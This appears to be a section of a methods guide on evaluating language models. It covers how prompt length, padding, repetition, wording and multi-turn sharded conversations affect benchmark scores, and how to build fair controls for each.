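a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σ e^sⱼ)

Suppose s is 10 and every padding token has a score of 0. With 1,000 padding tokens, the fact receives 96% of the attention. Adding a single rival token that also scores 10 cuts this to about half. Padding alone can also reduce the share substantially, to 42% with 30,000 padding tokens.

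When Liu filled the prompt with statements of the same form as the relevant one, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and above dropped to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Statements in the same format about other things made hardly any difference. A prompt that gives the river more than one code has more than one correct answer, so even a perfect reader could only guess, and accuracy on it is a poor measure of distraction. Irrelevant text in a control prompt should therefore contain no rival answer.

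### Length and written reasoning in recent models

Padding still affects models released in 2026. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and let the models reason in writing for as long as they needed.

| Model | Problem alone (% correct) | After Shakespeare (% correct) | Change in length of reasoning |
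|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |

Every model wrote less. The researchers examined Qwen3-32B more closely on easier problems. Its first candidate answer came 12% sooner, and the part after it, where a model checks its work, was 36% shorter. To test whether the prompt itself caused this, they took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from the same point under different prompts. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first.

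A long prompt can lower a score by causing the model to write less. Researchers who compare prompts should record how much the model writes under each one, because otherwise they can't tell whether a low score comes from bad reasoning or from stopping early.

Longer prompts do not always reduce performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested prompts containing many separate items and reports that adding irrelevant text to each item made little difference to average performance, regardless of where in the item it appeared. The researchers labelled the text as irrelevant, which may have made it easier to ignore.

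The decline can also be abrupt. *ATLAS* (2026) covers 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and some of them then dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models without such drops. Two models can score similarly at one length and very differently at the next, so a comparison needs to include several lengths.

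Length is especially easy to confuse with difficulty, because harder problems often take more words to state. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied the number of steps in a proof. In a first regression, prompt length appeared to account for most of the errors and the number of steps for almost none. When the researchers kept the length the same for every number of steps, length and number of steps both had clear effects of similar size. On the problems with the shortest proofs, accuracy was 99% with prompts of about 130 tokens and 86% with prompts of about 2,600.

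### Repeating the prompt

The language models discussed here process text in one direction, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a prompt lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th, the model has processed every name before it reaches the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave the model the whole prompt twice, which let every token in the second copy draw on all of the first. On the fifty-name task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

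"Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs" compared single and repeated prompts for seven models in ten test settings, without written reasoning. It used McNemar's test, which is based only on the questions that a model gets right under one prompt and wrong under the other. At the 10% significance level, repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. If repetition had no effect, chance would produce three or four wins and as many losses. Two of the ten settings were tasks designed to show the benefit. They account for at most 14 wins, so at least 33 came from the 56 comparisons on standard benchmarks.

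Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt did not improve results, so the extra length did not cause the gains. The gains were also larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected if repetition helps by letting the model process the options again after the question. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition improved results in 5 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. The researchers suggest that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

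The benefit is less consistent in a small model. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens they estimated to be hardest to predict gave an average of 68.3%, so most of the benefit may come from a few informative words.

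A hint that restates part of the question might help for the same reason. To check, a researcher can repeat the question until the prompt is as long as the one with the hint. If the model still does better with the hint, the difference must come from something else.

### Padding as extra computation

Full stops did not help the models of early 2025, but some newer models do better with padding. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate numerical answer with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, it solved 51%, or about 53 more problems. Strings of dots, dummy Latin text and five copies of the problem worked about equally well.

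Earlier models had gained little or nothing from filler tokens. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports no benefit for GPT-3 on thirteen hard BIG-bench tasks, even in the probability it assigned to the right answer. Of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, only GPT-4 showed a possible gain, on one of four mathematics tasks.

Newer models don't all benefit either. These are some of Greenblatt's results on a set of arithmetic expressions:

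| Model | Problem once (% correct) | Followed by counting to 100 (% correct) | Problem ten times (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |

With counting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points lower on these expressions but 7 points higher on the competition problems. The amount of extra computation alone can't explain why its score fell on one kind of mathematics and rose on the other.

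Greenblatt suggests that repetition starts to help once a model passes a fairly sharp threshold of ability. If so, repetition resembles chain of thought, which also helps only above some level. However, these developers have not published the model sizes needed to test this against the 2022 definition. The prompt also changes the gap between models. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-4.1 by 31 points when the problem appears once and by almost 46 when it appears ten times.

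Padding may improve a model's score because the model does useful work at the extra positions, or because the padding changes how it reads the request, perhaps by suggesting that the question deserves care. Greenblatt tested one version of the second explanation on Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt said there would be padding but contained none, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. It scored 50.4% with unexplained padding and 51.1% with padding described as a distraction. What the prompt said about the padding made almost no difference, though the padding itself could still act as a cue.

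Varying the position of the padding gives a sharper test. Tokens before the question can't attend to it, so the model can't use them for computation specific to that question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that padding helped two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, only when it came between the question and the answer. Padding there raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

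They also copied the model's internal states at the padding positions from one problem into another that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. With 100 dots of padding, the model gave the answer to the first problem in 13% of cases. The padding positions must therefore hold some of the working, because a general cue to take care could not transfer a specific answer. The padding's content still mattered, since scrambled number or letter sequences raised accuracy by about 10 points less than ordered ones.

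In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) improved scores by placing rows of slashes before the question, where the model cannot yet work on it. The gains were mostly small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on 500 mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. They attribute the gains to a shift in the model's activations, and got similar gains by shifting the activations directly without adding any tokens. Padding seems able to help both by allowing extra computation and by shifting activations, so a researcher who finds a gain should try the same padding on each side of the question before attributing the gain to computation.

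In theory, padding can add computation, within limits. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count their inputs. Padding lets the model do more work in parallel, but it does not allow a longer chain of steps that depend on one another. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that which problems a padded transformer can solve depends heavily on numerical precision and the number of layers. These proofs describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting.

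With small models, the type of padding can matter more than the amount. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tried six kinds on open models and found gains of up to 12 points. More than 64 copies of the special token that developers use to fill empty space severely lowered accuracy in all but one model. The best kind varied by model and test. Choosing the best of many combinations after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, so a researcher should choose the combination on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

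### The wording of the question

A question can also change while its length, facts and answer stay nearly the same. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a language model reword 1,500 problems from three benchmarks, with about 20 versions of each. Some versions were more polite, some addressed the reader as a chef or a detective, and others rearranged the sentences. A second language model discarded versions that changed the answer. For each of eight models, the researchers calculated

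best = reported score + share of problems wrong in the original wording but right in at least one other

worst = reported score − share of problems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one other

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, with a best of 99.2% and a worst of 38.2%. The worst score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, so, as with exact match on a long answer, even a small failure rate per wording can produce a low score. If each of 20 rewordings independently caused the model to fail 4.4% of the problems it had originally solved, it would solve 41% of those problems in all 20 rewordings, and the worst score would be 38%. Phi-4's average over wordings could therefore be close to 90%. That average would be more useful for comparing models, and its spread across styles of wording would show how much a single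 score depends on style.

Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more right answers than they gain when problems are reworded, while the reverse is more often true of weak models. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that scores 95% has only 5 points to gain and 95 to lose. A more useful finding for comparing models is that largely the same kinds of rewording did the most harm across models, so a harmful style will tend to lower all their scores, although not by equal amounts. The researchers did not compare the language model's checks with human judgement, so some versions may also have changed the problem.

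Rewording is also a common way to look for leaked test questions, on the theory that a model that has memorised a question will fail when the words change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that ordinary sensitivity to wording can cause the same failures. In its tests, models failed some reworded questions after answering the originals correctly, but they also often answered a reworded question correctly after failing the original. Memory of the original can't explain those successes. A leak test should count changes in both directions, and a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of a leak if many wrong answers also become right.

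### Making the control match

To match two prompts in length, a researcher has to count tokens rather than words, and do so separately for each model because tokenizers differ. In one test, *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of how AI agents store memories, also controlled for position by adding shared text before and after the memories so that the question began at the same token position in both prompts. Otherwise, an effect of the question's position could be mistaken for an effect of the content.

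The control text should also match in form. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a count over 200 steps while its prompt contained a block of codes. The first irrelevant block differed from the relevant one in its heading, prose and length, and had a different effect. The researchers then made an irrelevant block with the same heading, layout and number of codes as the relevant one. The model miscounted in 19 of 20 runs with that block, 19 of 20 with the relevant block, and none without a block. The estimates were too imprecise to prove that the two blocks were equally harmful, but they did not support the researchers' prediction that relevance was the cause.

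Random text is a cruder control. Ovcharov measured how far solved examples shifted the internal state of twelve models, then replaced the examples with random text of equal length. The random text produced 11% to 79% of the original shift, depending on the model. The shift that remained after subtracting the effect of random text predicted which models the examples would help, with a correlation of 0.65 across only ten models, but the total shift did not. Random text differs from real examples in grammar and vocabulary as well as in meaning, so Ovcharov recommends also trying shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels.

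Testing with wrongly labeled examples would be especially informative when examples mainly teach the answer format. Mistral 7B's accuracy at sorting news articles into seven topics was 6.9% without examples and 54.4% with them. Guessing would give about 14%, so the model was probably failing to produce valid labels without examples.

The effect of padding varies with its type, so one control may not be enough. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) used four kinds of padding, each before and after the main text, and reported the range of scores across all eight prompts. English padding was especially harmful to some models' scores. A gain smaller than this range could come entirely from the choice of padding.

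### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a page of background helps a model answer a set of questions. The model scores 40% with the questions alone and 55% with the page, a raw gain of 15 points. When neutral padding of the same length replaces the page, the model scores 36%. The extra length therefore lowers the score by 4 points, and the gain at equal length is 55 − 36 = 19 points.

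The first figure is the right one for deciding whether to include the page. The second is a better estimate of what the page's content contributes, assuming its length does as much harm as the length of the padding. Three more prompts show where the 19 points come from.

| Prompt | What it contains | Score (%) | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The question and the answer format | 40 | Gives the starting point |
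| Padded | The same, with neutral text as long as the page | 36 | That extra length alone produces the gain |
| Repeated | The question again and again, to the same length | 43 | That rereading the question is enough |
| Irrelevant | A page of the same form on another subject, with no rival answer | 42 | That the page's style or layout is enough |
| Relevant | The page of background | 55 | Gives the result to explain |
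| Reordered | The same page with its paragraphs in another order | 49 | If it scores the same as the relevant page, that order matters |

The model scores 6 points higher with the irrelevant page than with the padding, so about a third of the 19 points may come from the page's form. The other 13 depend on its content. Reordering the paragraphs lowers the score by 6 points, so a test that used only one order would have measured the effect of the order as well as that of the facts.

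The number of answers that changed helps show whether the 4-point drop from added length is real. Suppose there are 500 questions, and padding turns 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. McNemar's test divides the difference by its standard error, giving (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), or about 2.6, which chance would rarely produce. If 140 right answers had become wrong and 120 wrong answers right, the net loss would still be 4 points, but the ratio would be only 1.2. The researcher should then treat the effect of length as unknown and report the 19 points with a wide margin of error.

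When the question is about emergence, every model size needs its own padded prompt. Suppose two models get these scores:

| Prompt | Small model (%) | Large model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 40 | 70 |
| Padded | 20 | 70 |
| Relevant | 40 | 85 |

Both models can use the background text. Compared with prompts of equal length that lack it, the text raises the small model's score by 20 points and the large model's by 15. The raw gain, which doesn't control for length, is zero for the small model and 15 points for the large one, because the longer prompt lowers the small model's score by 20 points. The raw gain therefore makes the ability to use background text seem to emerge with size.

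## Comparing a conversation with a single prompt

In a conversation, a model's last answer responds to a long prompt that the model partly wrote. To measure the effect of dialogue, a researcher has to give one model the same task in a single prompt and over several turns, with the same facts in both. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this by cutting existing test questions into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn. Models did much worse over several turns than with a single prompt. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named the study one of its outstanding papers, and several teams have repeated or extended it.

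### One problem in five pieces

One of the questions is a school word problem. Slightly reworded, it reads:

> Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but every 15 minutes 2 of them melt. When will he have 60?

The same problem in pieces, which Laban and colleagues call shards, looks like this:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
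3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 altogether.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, which fits the facts so far but is wrong for the whole problem. After the fifth piece, it has to abandon that answer.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others should make sense in any order. A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They then presented the problems in five ways. The table gives average scores for two models on four tasks.

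| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original question in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recapitulated | The sharded conversation, then a last turn that repeats every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Cumulative | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

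The full and concatenated prompts contain the same facts in different words, so the difference of about two points between their scores is the effect of rewording. That effect is too small to explain why the sharded scores are more than 30 points lower. The difference is small partly by design, because Laban and colleagues discarded any question on which the concatenated score was below 80% of the full score. But the concatenated score averaged about 95% of the full score across all the models in the main experiment, well above that cutoff.

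The concatenated prompt matters more for small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on writing database queries. The model scored 54.5% with the full prompt, 33.2% with the concatenated prompt and 25.3% in the sharded conversation. A researcher who compared only the full and sharded scores would attribute the whole 29-point loss to dialogue, although 21 of those points came from rewording.

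Comparing the recapitulated condition with the concatenated prompt isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. In both, the last message contains every piece, so the model does not need anything from earlier turns, but the recapitulated condition keeps those turns in the context. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the earlier turns and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though both models had, if anything, more chances to answer.

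The cumulative condition tests whether the models do worse because they have to look back for earlier pieces. Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss from full to sharded for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, so having to look back explains at most part of the loss. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues divided 31 questions into two to eight pieces, and both models already did much worse with just two.

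### What the published percentages refer to

The main experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. Each model attempted 600 questions ten times in each of the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, producing over 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than with the full prompt.

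Laban and colleagues report the loss in three ways. In their introduction, the average score falls from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. In the abstract and results, the loss is 39%, which they calculated from ratios. For each model, they divided the sharded score on each task by the full score and averaged these ratios over the tasks. The mean for the 15 models is 61%.

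The third figure, 35%, appears only in the caption of the first illustration, with no explanation of how it was calculated. It may be a drop in percentage points. On the four tasks with answers that are either right or wrong, the scores in the main table average 84% for full prompts and 49% for sharded conversations, a difference of 35 points. The 90% and 65% are harder to trace. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 78% on full prompts across the six tasks, so 90% can't be an average over all six.

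### Aptitude and unreliability

A model can lose 30 points because it can no longer solve some of the questions, or because it now solves many of them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each question to calculate two measures, which they then averaged over questions:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

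They illustrate the difference with ten questions. With full prompts, a model solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, so its average is 90%, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. Suppose its average in conversation is 60%. If it solves six questions every time and the other four never, its aptitude falls to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of nine questions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises to 90.

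Laban and colleagues conclude that unreliability accounts for most of the loss in performance from the full to the sharded setting. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, the best and worst runs of the same question differed by about 50 points on average.

That conclusion depends partly on how coarse the measures are. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a question that a model solves in eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If the model solves it in only two of ten runs, both numbers are still 100, although the average score has fallen by 60 points. The measures do show that models in conversation usually fail some of the time rather than always, but they are less good at separating lost aptitude from added unreliability. A chart of how many questions a model solved in none, one, two or more of its ten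 runs would be more informative.

Removing the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of tokens still leaves its results in conversation unreliable. When Laban and colleagues did this, unreliability with the full prompt fell to 2.8 for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but in conversation it was still about 30 for both. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change a token, and one changed token in an early turn can alter the rest of the conversation. Researchers therefore need to run each conversation several times, even with settings that should give the same answer every time.

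### Repeated attempts

In the sharded condition, a conversation ends as soon as the model gives a right answer, or when no pieces are left to reveal. A five-piece question therefore allows up to five attempts, while the full prompt allows one. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

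The score rises from 30% to 83% with no improvement in the model. The inflation in real sharded conversations must be smaller, because early attempts lack some of the facts and later ones tend to repeat earlier mistakes. But a model that guesses "five hours" after Jay's first message still gets full credit, with no chance to change its answer later. This bias favours the conversation, so the true loss from dialogue is probably larger than reported. The same bias would be a far more serious problem for a study claiming that dialogue helps.

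To correct for this, evaluators can either score only the answer given after the last piece, or allow the single prompt as many attempts as the conversation, with the same stopping rule. The right choice depends on what the turns are supposed to add.

| What the turns add | Example | Fair single-prompt comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since they only divide the task | Jay's five pieces, with only the last answer marked | All five pieces in one prompt, one attempt |
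| Attempts | The user asks for another try until the answer is right | The full prompt, with the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule |
| Information | The user remarks that the answer ignores melting | The full prompt with the same remark included |

In practice these overlap. Even "wrong, try again" contains information. Someone guessing blindly among four options has a 44% chance of finding the right one in two independent guesses, but a 50% chance if they will be told when the first guess is wrong, because they can then rule out that option.

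Some tasks can be divided across turns without lowering the score. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents, giving them two new sentences per turn, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the entire answer. Scores seem to fall when later pieces force the model to revise what it has already done.

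Conversation turns that add information can improve performance. Laban and colleagues cite work by Vijayvargiya and others in which software agents resolved more vaguely described code problems when follow-up exchanges supplied the missing details. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, describes a word-guessing game in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models when each player received the best guess so far. Selecting the best guess requires knowing how good each one is, so those players received information as well as extra attempts. Neither result shows that dialogue would help if the same information were available from the start.

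### The simulated user

The user in these conversations is a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It is given all the pieces, chooses the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rewords it to sound natural. Separate components, also run by GPT-4o-mini, decide whether a reply contains an answer and extract it. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations by hand and found that errors in these steps disadvantaged the tested model in about 2% of the conversations, far too few to explain a loss of 35 points.

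The simulated user causes more difficulty in comparisons between models. If a model's reply includes a question about how fast the snowballs melt, the user may supply that piece next, but otherwise may leave it until last. Two models therefore have different conversations about the same question, and part of the difference between their scores may come from what the user told them and when.

The simulated user is also unusually helpful, since it never changes its mind and usually continues until it has revealed everything. Laban and colleagues therefore expect models to do even worse with real users. They may be right, but a real user can also notice and correct a wrong assumption, which the simulated user is not supposed to do.

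### How a model's earlier answers affect its later ones

In the conversation logs, models seem to answer too soon and then hold on to what they wrote. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 31% when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64% when it waited until the last fifth. Correct programs from conversations were 27% longer than those written from full prompts, apparently because they contained leftovers from earlier drafts. These are correlations, and a question that invites an early guess may also be harder. Experiments that change only the conversation history give stronger evidence.

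*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) took finished sharded conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its last answer again. This raised scores by an average of 2.7 points across five models and six tasks. The gap between full prompts and sharded conversations averaged about 19 points, so removing the model's own words recovered roughly a seventh of it.

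The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Without the models' earlier replies, scores rose by 22 points on calls to other software but fell by 13 on Python, presumably because a draft program is useful to build on. DeepSeek V3.2 did 15 points worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

The content of the replies evidently mattered more than their length, so a shorter history does not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when "Acknowledged" appeared only once. The control is imperfect because they matched words rather than tokens.

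Recapitulation does the opposite, keeping the model's earlier answers and gathering the scattered facts into one message. It recovered about half of the gap between the sharded and concatenated scores for the two GPT-4o models. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that scattering the facts and keeping the model's earlier answers both contribute to the loss.

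Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single prompt. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. As with the repeated attempts above, the number of tries inflates this figure. They tried about six replacements per conversation, and if each had a 15% chance of improving the result by luck, 62% of conversations would improve at least once. They have better evidence from 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, where replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the rest of the conversation without a replacement. Of the 219 replacements, 57 helped and 35 did harm.

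*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that omitting a model's earlier replies partly restored its accuracy on sharded mathematics problems. The study also used another language model to look for mistakes carried over from earlier replies in real conversations, and it flagged 14% of GPT-5.2's turns. When filler text of the same length replaced the earlier replies, none of the 96 flagged mistakes in the three most common categories recurred. This makes length alone an unlikely cause, although some of the result was inevitable, because a model can't carry over an invented fact from a history that no longer contains it.

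A mistake may also make further mistakes more likely even if the model doesn't copy it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this on a simple task where the model looked up numbers and kept a running total. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy, but asking it to check its work did not solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the effect occurred regardless of size in Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B, and disappeared when they reasoned in writing before each answer. In the sharded conversations, however, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as the other models. Reasoning in writing can help a model correct a bad sum but not supply a fact the user hasn't mentioned yet, and longer replies leave more room for guesses about that fact.

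Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how strongly behaviour in one turn predicts behaviour in the next. They asked models a series of questions and recorded whether each reply showed a particular behaviour, such as refusing to answer. They then added two probabilities:

persistence = P(refuses, given that it refused last time) + P(answers, given that it answered last time)

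The effect of the previous turn can be measured by adding the chance that a model refuses after a refusal to the chance that it answers after an answer. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. Any amount above 1 is how much more likely a refusal is after a refusal than after an answer. On one set of risky requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, so the sum was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The average over six datasets was 1.31. For wrong answers to factual questions, the sum was only about 1.12.

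Much of this persistence may come from the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so a request that deserved a refusal often followed another such request. Shuffling the questions greatly weakened the persistence, but that would happen whether it came from the questions or from the previous turns. A better test, which they ran only on Llama 3.1 8B, compared replies to the same question after different previous turns. The sums in this test were about 1.03 for factual mistakes, 1.05 and 1.17 for refusals, and 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy (going along with an answer the user has suggested). The previous turn still affected the replies, but for factual mistakes the effect was about three percentage points.

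Simhi and colleagues also compared the model's average internal state when it shows a behaviour with its average state when it doesn't. The behaviour was more persistent when the two states were further apart, with a correlation of 0.78 across 18 combinations of model and dataset. They describe the model as caught in a "geometric trap", but the correlation doesn't establish that the distance causes the persistence.

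### Whether the model has lost the ability

Chen and colleagues argue that a model in a sharded conversation still has the ability it shows with a single prompt but fails to use it. To test this, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait or ask for details while facts were missing, which raised its score on sharded mathematics problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. They then trained the model to make its last answer in the conversation match the answer it would give to the concatenated prompt. This raised the score to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's 71.5% on concatenated prompts.

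This is stronger evidence than most fine-tuning results because the model learned to imitate its own answers, so the training supplied no solutions from a source better at mathematics. Across five models, the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost performance. Four attempts to do this without training, by instructing the model to wait or having a model judge whether it was ready to answer, made little difference.

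Other training methods also reduce the loss. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary in place of the whole history, and these models did better even when they later received the whole history. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports similar progress from rewarding models for waiting to answer until they have enough information. A low score in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, though it is a fair measure of what a user would get.

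### Newer and larger models

Laban's team repeated the test on models released since GPT-5, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Part of the improvement may come from a change of baseline, because the article compares sharded conversations with concatenated prompts. The loss in the original study was about 36% by that comparison.

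Li and colleagues found losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. They scored only the last answer, which, if anything, should have made the losses larger than under the original rule. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on full prompts but not the smallest loss, so doing well on single prompts doesn't guarantee doing well in conversation.

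These models differ in training as well as size, and the developers of several have not published their sizes. The five models that Chen and colleagues tested have known sizes, although they come from four families. These are their scores on mathematics before the extra training:

| Model | Concatenated (%) | Sharded (%) | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the concatenated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
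| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 21.0 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 26.1 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 37% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 27.8 | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 28.2 | 32% |

The loss grows with model size when measured in points, but shows no clear trend as a share of the starting score. The original study's results for two Llama models are similar. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the 8B model lost 27 points and the 70B model lost 33, but over all the tasks both kept a little under two thirds of their full-prompt scores. Whether dialogue and scale interact statistically therefore depends on the unit, which researchers should choose before seeing the results.

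*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because the difficulty is working out what the user means. This is convincing for the early turns, since no model can know that Jay's snowballs melt before he mentions it, but less so for the last turn, when the model has all the facts and only needs to set aside its earlier guesses. A larger model might learn to do that, but there is little sign from the models tested so far that size is enough.

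The choice between a conversation and a single prompt can also change how an ability appears to grow. On database queries, the same five models scored from 33% to 85% with the concatenated prompt, but only from 25% to 40% in conversation. Testing them only in conversation would show much smaller differences between the models and might suggest that none of them does the task well.

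## Separating the user's contribution from the model's

The simulated user in the sharded conversations had a fixed list of facts to reveal. Real people also adjust what they write to the model they are using. They may give detailed instructions to a model that follows them and simpler ones to a model that ignores much of what they ask. Comparing people who use a small model with people who use a large one therefore measures the combined effect of different models and different prompts.

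### Running the same prompts on two models

Replay, which means giving prompts written for one model unchanged to another, can separate these changes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) used it in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* to analyse an experiment from December 2023. They paid 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, and analysed each person's first ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. Participants did not know which one they had.

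To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and measured their average similarity to the target, using a neural network that represents pictures as lists of numbers. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same in both groups, so the extra words were probably not filler.

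Some weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from both groups on both models. They reran even the original pairings, so that any changes to the models in the meantime could not affect the comparison. These are the scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

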